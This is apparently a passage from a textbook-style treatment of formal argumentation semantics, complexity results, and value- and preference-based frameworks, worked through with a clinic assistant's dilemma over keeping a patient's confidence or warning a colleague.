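When there are several extensions, a reasoner needs a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. Sceptical acceptance requires an argument to belong to every extension, while credulous acceptance requires it to belong to at least one. The two coincide under the grounded semantics, which has only one extension. Under the preferred semantics, the reasoner accepts both K and W credulously but neither sceptically. The assistant can therefore use credulous acceptance to show a doctor which positions are defensible, but not as a list of instructions, because it can't do what both arguments recommend.

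The number of extensions that contain an argument does not measure its strength. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective that reuses Dung's title 25 years later, gives a medical example. Guidelines support one drug and a recent trial supports another, so the two arguments attack each other. Some experts attack the argument for the second drug by saying that the trial had too little evidence, and other experts disagree with them. This gives three preferred extensions. The guideline drug belongs to two of them, because the argument for it can be accepted whichever group of experts is right, while the trial drug belongs only to the one containing the argument of the trial's defenders. Nobody has assessed how strong the guidelines are or how likely the critics are to be right, so the two-to-one count does not measure the probability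 that the guideline drug is better.

The graph, like a partial order of default rules, is the same whether the reasons for K and W are equal, incommensurable or unranked. Horty's disjunctive account could derive "save the first twin or the second" because its rules have conclusions that logic can combine. Dung's arguments have no content, so a program has to look up what K and W recommend before it can derive "keep the confidence or warn her".

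Now remove J and add two other arguments:

- N: nothing need be done today.
- S: call the supervising doctor today.

The doctor is bound by the clinic's promise, so calling her would not break the confidence. K and W each require action today, so both attack N, and N attacks S. The grounded extension is now empty because there is no unattacked argument to start from. The preferred extensions are {K, S} and {W, S}, and both are stable. S belongs to both because K and W each defend it by attacking N. A sceptical reasoner using preferred extensions would call the doctor without knowing whether to warn the colleague.

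S needs that help because {S} doesn't attack N and so is not admissible. The defence of every argument in a grounded extension traces back to an argument that nothing attacks, and no such argument exists here. If we added J back, the procedure would accept J in the first round, K in the second and S in the third.

The "ideal" semantics selects the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. Baroni and colleagues explain it as a meeting at which each participant defends one preferred extension. In the clinic example, both participants accept S and reject N, but they disagree about what defeats N. The set they share, {S}, therefore cannot defend itself, so the ideal extension is empty.

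### Floating conclusions

In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) objects to accepting a conclusion just because every extension supports it. A conclusion is called floating when different arguments support it in different extensions. In a variant of the Nixon example, Quakers tend to be doves and Republicans hawks. If doves and hawks both count as politically extreme, every extension supports the conclusion that Nixon is extreme, but no single argument for it appears in every extension.

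A sceptical reasoner can look for either the arguments or the conclusions that all the extensions share. Only the second method yields floating conclusions. Both methods yield S, since the same argument appears in both preferred extensions and only its defender changes. But this result depends on how the designer wrote the case. Suppose K instead led to "call the doctor to treat the patient" and W to "call the doctor to sign the warning". "Call the doctor" would then be a floating conclusion, and a reasoner who looked for shared arguments would not accept it.

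In Horty's main example, your dying parents each have half a million dollars. You want to put a large deposit on a yacht, which you will lose unless you inherit at least half a million. Your brother writes that Father is leaving his money to him, but Mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister writes that Mother is leaving her money to her, but Father is leaving his to you. Both siblings are extremely reliable, and both letters imply that you will inherit half a million. But the letters contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, and both may be. If Father leaves his money to your brother and Mother leaves hers to your sister, you get nothing.

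Horty suspects that floating conclusions are attractive because they resemble a valid form of reasoning: if B or C is true, and each implies A, then A is true. But nothing guarantees that any of the extensions is correct. Horty asks whether the sister's letter should make you less confident of inheriting than you were after reading only the brother's. If so, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a single unopposed argument.

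Horty considers two objections. The first is that the designer should split each letter into two separate claims. This produces four extensions, and you inherit nothing in one of them, so the unwanted conclusion disappears. Horty calls this "wishful formalization" because the designer adjusts the input to get the desired answer. The second is that the decision depends on the stakes, since many people would risk a one-dollar deposit. Horty finds this intriguing but points out that logics would then have to grade conclusions by how well the premises support them.

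Prakken replies that readers of such examples add information of their own. When two witnesses contradict each other, we normally trust both less. If the designer adds that principle as an argument that undercuts both testimonies, the floating conclusion disappears without any change to the logic. Prakken would still accept some floating conclusions. For example, if a judge finds that the defendant committed a tort under either of two conflicting interpretations of a legal norm, there seems no need to choose between them. The grounded semantics cannot produce such conclusions, which Prakken says most people regard as a drawback.

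Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, turn this into a general policy of accepting a floating conclusion unless there is a reason not to. They identify two such reasons: the conflict discredits the sources, as with the letters, or there is a plausible middle position from which the conclusion doesn't follow. If Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, she probably lives in one of those cities. But Carol's two cities are College Park and Alexandria, both near Washington, and she might well live in Washington instead. The researchers based the policy on the intuitions of people they asked informally, mostly academics.

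Legal systems also differ in how they treat floating conclusions. Suppose police find a man with stolen jewellery, and he claims to have bought it. Stealing and buying stolen goods are both crimes. According to Schuster and colleagues, a German court can convict him of the crime with the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court cannot convict him without evidence of which crime he committed.

In the clinic, the promise and the danger support incompatible acts, but that doesn't suggest that the promise was never made or that the danger is unreal. Conflicting testimony, by contrast, can give us reason to doubt its sources. The argument for calling the doctor is therefore stronger than the argument for buying the yacht.

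A middle position would weaken it, though. Suppose an argument M, for waiting until the patient's own doctor returns tomorrow, conflicts with both K and W but not with N. There are now three preferred extensions: {K, S}, {W, S} and {M, N}. The sceptical reasoner no longer accepts S, because waiting has become a defensible position. Whether S is accepted therefore depends on whether the designer thought of M.

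### Circles of three

In an earlier example, Rachael reported that Eric was unreliable, and Susan reported that Rachael was unreliable. Suppose Eric now reports that Susan is unreliable. Rachael's report attacks Eric's, Eric's attacks Susan's, and Susan's attacks Rachael's.

A conflict-free set can contain at most one of the three reports. The set containing only Eric's report attacks Susan's but not Rachael's, so it is not stable. It is not admissible either, because Rachael's report attacks Eric's and the set does not attack Rachael's in return. The same reasoning applies to the other two reports, and the empty set is not stable because it attacks nothing. The framework therefore has no stable extension, and its grounded extension and only preferred extension are both empty.

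In a circle of four reports, a reasoner could accept every second one. This fails in a circle with an odd number of reports, because two neighbours would be both accepted or both rejected. Dung proved that a finite framework without odd circles has at least one stable extension and that all its preferred extensions are stable.

One odd circle can leave a much larger framework with no stable extension. Suppose the three reports concern a missing key, and a designer adds them to the framework with J, K and W. Nothing outside the circle attacks it. If the combined framework had a stable extension, it would have to attack every report it left out, and only another of the three reports could do so. The accepted reports would then form a stable extension of the circle alone, but the circle has none.

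The result depends on the circle having no outside attacker. If a door log proved Eric's report false, the log would be *in*, Eric's report *out*, Susan's *in* and Rachael's *out*. J, K, the log and Susan's report would then form a stable extension.

Dung does not think a missing stable extension means the framework contains a mistake. In one example, people try to arrange marriages in which no two people would rather have each other than their partners. A man and a woman love each other, while three other people each love the next in a circle. No stable marriage is possible among the three, so there is no stable extension. The only preferred extension still includes the couple's marriage. Similarly, adding the dispute about the key leaves {J, K} as the clinic's preferred extension.

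A designer who wants as few undecided arguments as possible can use "semi-stable" extensions, the complete extensions that leave the smallest sets of arguments undecided. They always exist in finite frameworks, and they are the same as the stable extensions if there are any. With the dispute about the key added, the semi-stable extension is also {J, K}. A program that uses stable extensions instead must first check that one exists, as with default logic. If none exists, sceptical acceptance would let in both K and W.

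Some researchers think odd and even circles should be treated the same way. Under a semantics called CF2, a reasoner may accept any one of the three reports, even though it cannot defend that report against its attacker. This seems wrong for witnesses who discredit one another, since none of them deserves more trust than the others. It is more reasonable when an agent must choose one of three options that each beat the next. The graph is the same in both cases, so the designer has to know what the arrows mean before choosing a semantics.

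### No verdict, or a verdict withheld

If the framework is all an assistant has to go on, it is not abstaining when it reports no verdict between K and W. If it still reported no verdict after learning of J, it would be withholding an answer that follows from its own reasons. Before learning of J, the assistant could wait for new information. *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, by Yu, van der Torre and Markovich, describes a system called Jiminy that combines the norms of several parties and can suspend a decision so that more information can emerge. In the clinic, waiting would help only if an argument like J might turn up, and in the meantime nobody would warn the colleague.

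With N and S in the framework, the choice of semantics determines whether the assistant defers. Calling the doctor would let her decide whether to warn the colleague. A sceptical reasoner accepts an argument for the call under the preferred semantics but not under the grounded semantics. The assistant therefore has less reason to ask for help under the grounded semantics, even though it is the more cautious of the two.

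| Arguments | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | Consequence for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, W | Empty | {K}, {W} | {K}, {W} | No verdict between K and W, so none to withhold |
| J, K, W | {J, K} | {J, K} | {J, K} | Verdict to keep the confidence; withholding it would be abstention |
| K, W, N, S | Empty | {K, S}, {W, S} | {K, S}, {W, S} | Grounded: no verdict. Preferred and stable, read sceptically: call the doctor, but no verdict between K and W |
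| Circle of three reports | Empty | Empty | None | No verdict about whom to believe |
| J, K, W and a separate circle | {J, K} | {J, K} | None | Grounded and preferred: keep the confidence. Stable: no verdict, because of a dispute unrelated to the patient |

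## Undecided arguments, undecidable questions and computations that take too long

When a program labels both K (keep the confidence) and W (warn the colleague) undecided, it has finished computing. Running it for longer would change nothing, because the reasons it was given do not settle the matter. Undecided arguments are easy to confuse with undecidable questions, for which no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. They are also easy to confuse with computations that take too long, such as one that would find the answer only after the colleague arrives at work.

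### Grades of undecidedness

With N (nothing need be done today) and S (call the supervising doctor today) in the framework, the grounded labelling leaves all four arguments undecided, even though the case for S looks better than the case for N. Wu and Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments*, separate such arguments by considering every complete labelling. Each complete extension has one complete labelling, in which the extension's members are *in* and the other arguments are labelled as in the grounded procedure. An argument's justification status is the set of labels it has across all the complete labellings.

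The clinic's framework has three complete labellings. In the first, K and S are *in* and the other arguments are *out*. In the second, W and S are *in* and the others are *out*. In the third, every argument is undecided. S is therefore never *out*, and N is never *in*. In *An Overview of Labelling-Based Justification Status*, Caminada ranks the possible statuses from acceptance to rejection, giving the two borderline statuses the same rank.

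| Status | Possible labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong accept | *in* | J (the threat was a joke), if we add it |
| Weak accept | *in*, undecided | S |
| Undetermined borderline | *in*, *out*, undecided | K and W |
| Determined borderline | undecided | Three witnesses who discredit one another in a circle |
| Weak reject | *out*, undecided | N |
| Strong reject | *out* | W, if we add J |

If an argument is labelled *in* by one complete labelling and *out* by another, the grounded labelling, which is also complete, leaves it undecided. So no argument can have only the labels *in* and *out* across all complete labellings.

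A program can find the status without listing the labellings:

1. If the argument is in the grounded extension, the status is strong accept.
2. If the grounded extension attacks it, the status is strong reject.
3. Otherwise, the program checks whether some admissible set contains the argument and whether some admissible set attacks it. If both are true, the status is undetermined borderline, and if neither is, determined borderline. If only the first is true, the status is weak accept, and if only the second is, weak reject.

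The assistant should report the two borderline statuses differently. A doctor can defend either keeping the confidence or warning the colleague, so the assistant can present both positions. The assistant can't defend accepting or rejecting any of the three witnesses' reports, so it should say that it has no basis for relying on any of them.

A "weak accept" argument can rest on strong reasons, and it can be missing from some preferred extensions. Suppose the only objection to calling the doctor is a note that also attacks itself, and that K attacks the note but W does not. The preferred extension with K contains the call, but the one with W leaves it out because nothing in that extension attacks the note. The call is still weakly accepted, since no admissible set contains the note. Caminada leaves it to the application whether weak acceptance is enough to act on.

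A report should also name the semantics. Under the preferred semantics, K is *in* in one labelling and *out* in the other, so it is never undecided. Under the stable semantics, every argument has an empty status if no stable labelling exists, as in the dispute about the missing key. The program should report this as a fact about the framework, because the doctor can learn nothing about K from it.

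### Finite and infinite frameworks

Every acceptance question about a finite framework is decidable. A framework with *n* arguments has 2ⁿ sets of arguments, and a program can test each set for conflicts and defence, keep the extensions, and check whether some or all of them contain the argument in question. The four arguments K, W, N and S give only 16 sets to test.

Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, point out that a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many arguments. What a program can determine about these arguments depends on how many attackers each one has. If each has finitely many, and a program can list them, the grounded procedure reaches each acceptable argument after a finite number of rounds, so a program can confirm that the argument is acceptable. But if it has not confirmed this after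 a million rounds, it may have no way to determine whether more rounds would.

Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, show that even whether the grounded extension is empty can be undecidable. Given any computer program *p*, we can create two arguments, A*ₛ* and B*ₛ*, for each number *s*. B*ₛ* attacks itself, and also attacks A*ₛ* unless *p* stops within *s* steps. If *p* ever stops, some A*ₛ* has no attacker, so the grounded extension is not empty. If *p* runs forever, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. A general test for emptiness would therefore solve the halting problem (whether a given program stops), which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

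An argument is credulously accepted under the preferred semantics if some preferred extension contains it. A program can eventually refute a false claim that an argument is accepted in this sense, but can't always confirm a true one. *Complexity in finitary argumentation (extended version)* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) shows the same for credulous acceptance under the stable semantics, and for whether a stable extension exists. If arguments can have infinitely many attackers, no finite computation gives useful evidence either way on these questions.

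A designer can make any of these questions decidable by limiting how many arguments the rules may generate, but the limit can determine the answer. Suppose each argument in an endless chain attacks the one before it. The program rejects the first argument if the designer cuts the chain after ten arguments, and accepts it if the cut comes after eleven. In the full chain, the grounded semantics leaves the first argument undecided. An assistant that uses such a limit should disclose it and check whether a slightly different limit changes the result.

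### Can a program certify another program's conduct?

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses the halting problem to construct a moral choice for a robot. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software that controls a railway switch. The robot must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if some input would make it send a train onto a track where people are working. The robot has the full source code, and everything is deterministic. One choice is clearly right in each case, but no algorithm makes the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver.

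Whether the engineer's software is dangerous remains undecidable even if she promises that it always finishes quickly. For any program *p*, she could write software that reads an input of length *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of *p*, and switches the train onto the occupied track if *p* has stopped by then. The software finishes on every input, but it is dangerous on some input exactly if *p* eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem.

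The robot could still test the inputs one by one. It will eventually find an input that proves the software is dangerous if it is, but if the software is safe, the tests never end and an innocent engineer stays in custody.

This result concerns a method that must work for all programs, and it does not show that anyone would fail to verify a particular one. For any single program the right answer is either "release" or "detain", so a trivial algorithm that prints the right answer exists, even if nobody knows which answer that is. Englert and colleagues accept that algorithms can settle many instances, and they leave open how common the hard ones are. They do not claim that a human guard would do better. They recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. This moves the burden to the programmer, who can write the software so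 that a proof is possible.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for building systems that always halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network does so because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its inputs are *L* bits long, a program could in principle check all 2*ᴸ* of them, but this would take too long for large *L*. Running a "judge function" on each output and replacing any output it rejects with a safe default requires less computation. An agent that calls the network in a loop might run forever, but limiting the number of steps guarantees that it halts.

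The filter only works if someone has already written the judge function, which must approve or reject every output and approve at least one for every input. The function therefore needs a verdict on K and W, and it cannot represent a case in which every option is forbidden. The guarantee that the check halts does not settle a conflict of reasons.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that undecidability returns if the guarantee must cover every possible finite hardware configuration, or if one algorithm must determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. These results matter to a developer who wants one method to certify all future versions. But Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped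 changing can have a lasting certificate, does not follow. A developer could prove that updates which change only an assistant's greeting will never remove its output filter, even though each update changes the assistant's behaviour.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the example of a military drone to draw a still broader conclusion, that machines which learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. The drone has locked onto a base when civilians gather there. It starts recomputing whether to strike, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the computation will end, so it may strike because it never reached a new decision. However, the halting problem does not prevent engineers from giving the drone a time limit and making it abort when the limit expires. The example better supports the narrower point that someone has to choose what a machine does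 while it is still computing. In the clinic, for instance, the colleague gets no warning until the assistant finishes.

### Answers that arrive too late

Testing every set of arguments is rarely practical. With 60 arguments there are about 10¹⁸ sets, and testing them at a billion per second would take over 36 years. Better algorithms exist, but how much they help depends on the question. The table combines results collected by Andrews and San Mauro with results from Dunne's *On Concise Encodings of Preferred Extensions*.

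| Question about a finite framework | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an extension exist? | Always | Always | NP-complete |
| Does some extension contain this argument? | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do all extensions contain it? | Polynomial | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this set an extension? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial |

"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of arguments. The grounded procedure is polynomial because each round before the last labels at least one new argument. For an NP-complete question, a program can quickly check evidence for a "yes", such as an admissible set containing K, but nobody knows how to find such evidence quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete question, a program can quickly check evidence for a "no" instead.

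Sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics, the rule that led the assistant to call the doctor, is the hardest problem in the table. A preferred extension that omits the argument would prove that the answer is "no", but checking that a set is preferred is coNP-complete, because it means ruling out any larger admissible set. Weak acceptance is easier to compute, as Caminada notes, since it needs only the grounded extension and searches for admissible sets. A designer could use it as a faster test, but the example of the note that attacks itself shows that it can accept arguments that sceptical acceptance does not.

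A framework can have too many preferred extensions for a clinic to compute once and store for repeated use. Suppose 60 arguments form 20 groups of three, and each argument attacks the other two in its group. A preferred extension contains one argument from each group, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, preferred extensions. Dunne proves that, unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt, no general scheme can store preferred extensions compactly while also allowing fast lookup and efficient verification of the stored data. Even with a complete list of the credulously accepted arguments, checking whether a set is preferred is no easier in the worst case.

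Solvers, the programs that compute extensions, often translate the framework into a problem for which efficient software exists. In *Preferred extensions as stable models*, Nieves, Cortés and Osorio (2008) write a logical formula that describes when each argument is defeated. The solutions that defeat as few arguments as possible correspond to the preferred extensions, so general-purpose logic solvers can find them. The formula has at most 2*n*² clauses for *n* arguments, so solving it is harder than writing it.

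The complexity classes describe the worst case, so they do not predict how long a solver will take on one clinic's framework. A framework without circles, for example, is easy under all three semantics because they all give the same extension. A designer should therefore time the solver on frameworks like those the assistant will use, including the largest, before choosing a semantics and a deadline.

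### What the system may report

| What happened | An honest report |
|---|---|
| The program finished, and K and W are undetermined borderline | "On the arguments I have, you can defend either option" |
| The program finished, and no stable extension exists | "This method gives no result for these arguments as a whole" |
| A search that may never end has not confirmed an argument | "Not confirmed so far" |
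| A check of some software found neither a proof of safety nor a dangerous input | "Not shown to be safe or unsafe" |
| The program reached its deadline | "I ran out of time before finding an answer" |

If an assistant reports a timeout as a balance of reasons, the doctor may think both options are defensible when the arguments support only one. With J, K and W in the framework, the grounded procedure rejects W in its first round but doesn't label K until its second. If the program stops after the first round, K has no label, and reporting it as undecided would be false because one more round would have settled it.

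Some partial results are safe to report. The grounded procedure never changes a label once it has assigned it, so the assistant may report that it has rejected W even if it had no time to reach K. If a solver finds an admissible set containing K, it has shown that K is defensible in that framework, but failing to find one by the deadline does not show that K is indefensible. Similarly, finding one preferred extension that omits K proves that K is not sceptically accepted, but finding many that contain K does not prove that it is, because an extension the solver has not found may omit it.

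Irrelevant matters can also affect how long a computation takes. Suppose the patient adds ten unrelated disputes, each with three arguments that all attack one another. A solver that lists every preferred extension would now have to list 118,098 instead of two, although the case for warning the colleague is as strong as before. A solver that handled unconnected parts of the framework separately would avoid this. If the solver does not do so and the assistant stays silent by default after a timeout, the patient could prevent a warning by giving the assistant more to compute.

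## Ranking values and combining the views of several parties

A graph that contains only K (keep the confidence) and W (warn the colleague) cannot settle their conflict, because it records only that they attack each other. Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks also record the value each argument promotes. K promotes trust between patients and the clinic, and W promotes safety. Anyone who ranks one of these values above the other can then decide between K and W.

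Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, explain the idea with a trip to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because it is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Neither can deny the other's argument, so they could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Katie's ranking of comfort above speed explains why she picks the train and helps others predict what she will pick next time. Prakken had suggested accepting practical arguments credulously, which shows that both options are defensible but doesn't explain Katie's choice or help predict her next one.

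### How an audience decides

A value-based framework consists of Dung's arguments and attacks, a set of values, and a function that gives each argument one value. An audience is a ranking of all the values. To find out what an audience accepts, a program does the following:

1. It deletes every attack whose target promotes a higher-ranked value than the attacker does.
2. It computes the extensions of the graph that remains.

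An attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does.

In the clinic, an audience that ranks trust above safety deletes W's attack on K and accepts K, while an audience with the opposite ranking deletes K's attack on W and accepts W. Both arguments are therefore subjectively acceptable, but neither is objectively acceptable.

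Another argument, J, is that the threat was a joke. J is a factual claim, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson require every audience to rank truth above all other values, so J's attack on W succeeds for both audiences. Even the audience that puts safety first rejects W. This leaves K with no accepted attacker, so both audiences keep the confidence.

Suppose instead that the designer had assigned J the value of trust, because J supports keeping the confidence. The audience that ranks safety first would then delete J's attack on W and accept both that the threat was a joke and that the assistant should warn the colleague about it.

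A drawback of ranking truth first, though, is that even a flimsy factual claim outranks every value. An anonymous note saying that the patient was joking would defeat W as thoroughly as a recording would, unless the designer included a factual argument against the note.

### Is the dispute about a fact or a value?

Suppose one receptionist says the patient was joking and another says he was serious. Their reports attack each other and have the same rank, so the assistant can't choose between them however it ranks trust and safety. It can still work out what each audience would conclude if that audience knew which report was true.

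| Audience | If he was joking | If he was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Trust above safety | Keep the confidence | Keep the confidence |
| Safety above trust | Keep the confidence | Warn the colleague |

The assistant should find out whether he was joking if everyone concerned puts safety first, but it doesn't need to if everyone puts trust first. If they disagree about the ranking, evidence that he was joking would end the dispute, but evidence that he was serious would leave a disagreement about values that no further facts about the threat could resolve.

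An argument can be objectively acceptable even though another argument attacks it. In the previous sections, three witnesses discredited one another in a circle, and none of their arguments could be accepted. But suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, where A and B promote trust and C promotes safety. An audience that puts safety first deletes B's attack on C, so it accepts C, rejects A and accepts B. An audience that puts trust first deletes C's attack on A, so it accepts A, rejects B and accepts C. Both audiences accept C, even though B attacks it.

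More generally, if every cycle of attacks includes arguments with at least two different values, each audience has exactly one preferred extension. It is also the grounded extension, so a program can compute it quickly. Checking every audience is harder, because ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings.

Like the strict priority lists described earlier, audiences ignore how much is at stake and cannot represent incommensurable values. An assistant whose audience puts safety first would break the patient's confidence even over a threat to trip the colleague. If the designer allows a partial ranking that leaves trust and safety unranked, no attack fails, and the assistant again has one extension with K and another with W.

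The ranking of values can itself be disputed. In Sanjay Modgil's extended frameworks, arguments can attack attacks, so "safety matters more than trust here" is an argument that others can attack. This resembles Horty's rules about which rule has priority. Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that a value-based framework can also be converted into an ordinary graph in which the possible rankings are arguments. Objective acceptance then corresponds to sceptical acceptance, and subjective acceptance to credulous acceptance.

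### Merging two people's rankings

Katie and Trevor would both find it boring to travel alone, so company is a third value. There are now six arguments, because each person could take the train for comfort or the plane for speed, and the two could take either together for company. Bench-Capon and Atkinson combine the two rankings by treating Katie's comfort and Trevor's comfort as different values, and they do the same with speed. Company is a single value because either both have it or neither does, and the two rankings join at this value.

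| Katie's ranking | Trevor's ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, company, speed | Company, speed, comfort | Both take the train |
| Comfort, company, speed | Speed, company, comfort | Katie takes the train and Trevor flies |
| Company, comfort, speed | Company, speed, comfort | Two extensions: both take the train, or both fly |

In the last row, someone has to give way. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest that who does so might depend on who has the stronger opinion or is more conciliatory. Alternatively, once Katie sees the consequences, she may realise that she cares more about comfort than company, which would return them to the first row.

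That last possibility is also a weakness, because it gives Katie an incentive to overstate how much comfort matters to her. She is certain to get the train if she ranks comfort above company, but not if she ranks company first. If she changes her ranking, a program that merges stated rankings can't determine whether she has learned something about her values or is bargaining for the train.

### When a deleted attack hides a conflict

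Values are one source of preferences between arguments. In a preference-based framework, the designer can rank arguments for any reason, such as how certain their premises are. The usual method again ignores an attack if its target ranks higher than the attacker. Amgoud and Vesic show in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks* that ignoring such attacks can make a program accept two arguments that contradict each other.

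The problem arises only with one-way attacks. If two arguments attack each other and the program deletes one attack, the remaining attack still prevents it from accepting both arguments. But if A attacks a stronger argument B, and B doesn't attack A, deleting the attack leaves no record of the conflict, as happened with the joke filed under trust.

Their main example comes from logic. In a concrete version, the clinic is sure that the patient sent the message. It is less sure that he could have sent it only while logged in, and that he was not logged in. Together, the two less certain statements imply that he did not send it. This argument attacks the premise that he did. That premise by itself contradicts neither of the two statements, so it doesn't attack the argument in return. The program deletes the attack because the premise is more certain. It then accepts all three statements, along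 with the conclusion that he did not send the message.

Souhila Kaci has argued that conflicts should always be mutual, which would prevent this. Amgoud and Vesic reply that mutual attacks also produce inconsistent results when three or more statements clash only in combination, as these do.

Their repair keeps the original attacks and uses the preferences to compare whole sets of arguments. Any set without internal conflict ranks above any set with one, and the best sets are the extensions. For stable extensions, they prove that a program can get the same result by reversing each attack on an argument stronger than its attacker, instead of deleting the attack. In the example, this gives two extensions, both of which include the claim that the patient sent the message, and each drops one of the weaker statements. The repair also does not change the worst-case difficulty of the standard questions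 about stable extensions.

Reversal makes sense when "stronger" means "more certain", but not when a value outranks a fact. If the joke is classed under trust, an audience that puts safety first would reverse J's attack on W. Because safety matters more than trust, the assistant would then reject the claim that the patient was joking. That is consistent, but ranking safety above trust gives no evidence about whether he was joking. A designer therefore still needs to rank facts above values.

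### The Jiminy advisor

Trevor and Katie have the same three values, but the parties that an AI system affects may start from quite different rules. The Jiminy system mentioned earlier, from *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), gives each party its own set of rules and uses argumentation to look for an agreement.

In their main example, a smart speaker in a Norwegian home records something that suggests a grave danger to society. Three parties have supplied rules:

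| Party | Rules |
|---|---|
| Household | Protect users' privacy; report grave dangers to the authorities |
| Manufacturer | On detecting a danger, collect data without permission; being registered in Norway counts as doing business there |
| Law | The device must comply with the law; a business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation |

Jiminy looks for a resolution at four levels:

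1. It considers each party separately. The household's privacy rule defeats its own rule about reporting, so the household wants privacy, the manufacturer wants to collect data, and the law demands compliance. Every pair conflicts.
2. It puts all the parties' arguments into one graph. Two preferred extensions remain. In one, the speaker collects data and reports the danger, and in the other it protects privacy.
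3. It lets arguments combine rules from different parties. The manufacturer's rule about doing business in Norway and the law's rule about such businesses together produce a new argument for complying with the GDPR. There are now three extensions, so the conflict has become worse.
4. It ranks the parties according to the situation. If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If there is a danger, the law also outranks the household, but otherwise the household outranks the law.

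The ranking leaves one extension, in which the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger. The speaker does not protect the users' privacy or collect data without permission.

Combining rules sometimes works better than it did here. Liao and colleagues also consider a version in which the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy. In their system a permission defeats an obligation, so the third level resolves the conflict without ranking the parties. One of their examples is a permission for a professional to break a client's confidence if the client is a threat to someone. If the law in the clinic case contained that permission, it would defeat K, and W would remain.

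The speaker's decision depends heavily on which rules the designer has marked as incompatible. The example treats complying with the law and protecting privacy as incompatible, although it allows the speaker to protect privacy while complying with the GDPR. That seems odd, since the GDPR is itself a privacy law. If the designer removes only this incompatibility and keeps the same ranking, nothing defeats the household's privacy rule, and that rule defeats the household's rule about reporting. The speaker now obeys the law, protects privacy and doesn't report the danger.

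Conflict can remain even after the fourth level, and Jiminy must still send the device a recommendation. Liao and colleagues say Jiminy can either let the device choose without limits, or pick a largest possible group of extensions whose obligations don't conflict and pass those obligations on. They give no general rule for choosing between such groups. The first option constrains the device least when the parties disagree most. Similarly, the shield of the robot on the bridge removed nothing after the robot's two rules had defeated each other. Neither option is deferral, and a designer who wanted deferral would have to name someone who can answer questions in real time, because the parties cannot.

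The application determines how far up the levels Jiminy should go. A self-driving car could start at the first level and improve its recommendation until it runs out of time. In sensitive cases, the parties might agree to stop at the first level where no conflict remains, so that Jiminy ranks the parties only if nothing else works.

### Weighing the facts instead of the principles

A designer may not want to rank principles. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) attaches weights only to facts. In its example, a care robot offers medication to a seriously ill patient, who refuses it. Respect for autonomy supports accepting the refusal, while beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being, supports giving the medication.

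The risk of physical harm has a weight of 7 and the patient's refusal a weight of 9. An attack weighs as much as the lightest fact that the attacking argument uses. Both attacking arguments use both facts, so each attack weighs 7. The user also sets a budget for how much conflict to tolerate, and the program may ignore attacks up to that weight. With a budget of 0, there are two stable extensions, one for each principle. With a budget of 7, there is also a third, which satisfies both principles by recommending that the robot both give and withhold the medication.

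The robot cannot act on the third extension, but the weight of the attacks the user must ignore to accept it measures how serious the conflict is. If the patient were only mildly reluctant, with a refusal weight of 3, both attacks would weigh 3 and the user would have to ignore much less weight.

Baldi and colleagues also compare the weights of the two actions, which are 9 for withholding the medication and 7 for giving it. The system therefore slightly recommends withholding it, though a human may override this. But the comparison assumes that a 9 for reluctance and a 7 for risk are on the same scale. The designer gave the principles no weights, which in effect weights them equally.

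### Sorting rules by colour

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) presents a program that handles conflicts between many rules at once. The program draws a line between any two rules that conflict and colours the rules so that no line joins two of the same colour. It then scores each colour by how often its rules beat the rules they conflict with, and adopts all the rules of the highest-scoring colour. The designer chooses the legal policy that decides which of two conflicting rules wins: the later one, the one from the higher authority, or the more specific one. Since every conflict is mutual, each adopted rule defends itself, so the result is always an admissible set.

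However, colouring can tie unrelated conflicts together. In Joyce's example, a shop worker named Andy has two pairs of conflicting rules. He must keep company information secret but also share it with a partner firm, and he must answer the phone but also serve customers at the till. Suppose the policy favours secrecy over sharing and the till over the phone. If the program has coloured secrecy and the phone red, and sharing and the till blue, each colour includes one rule the policy favours and one it doesn't, so Andy follows a wrong rule whichever colour the program picks. Treating unconnected conflicts separately would avoid this.

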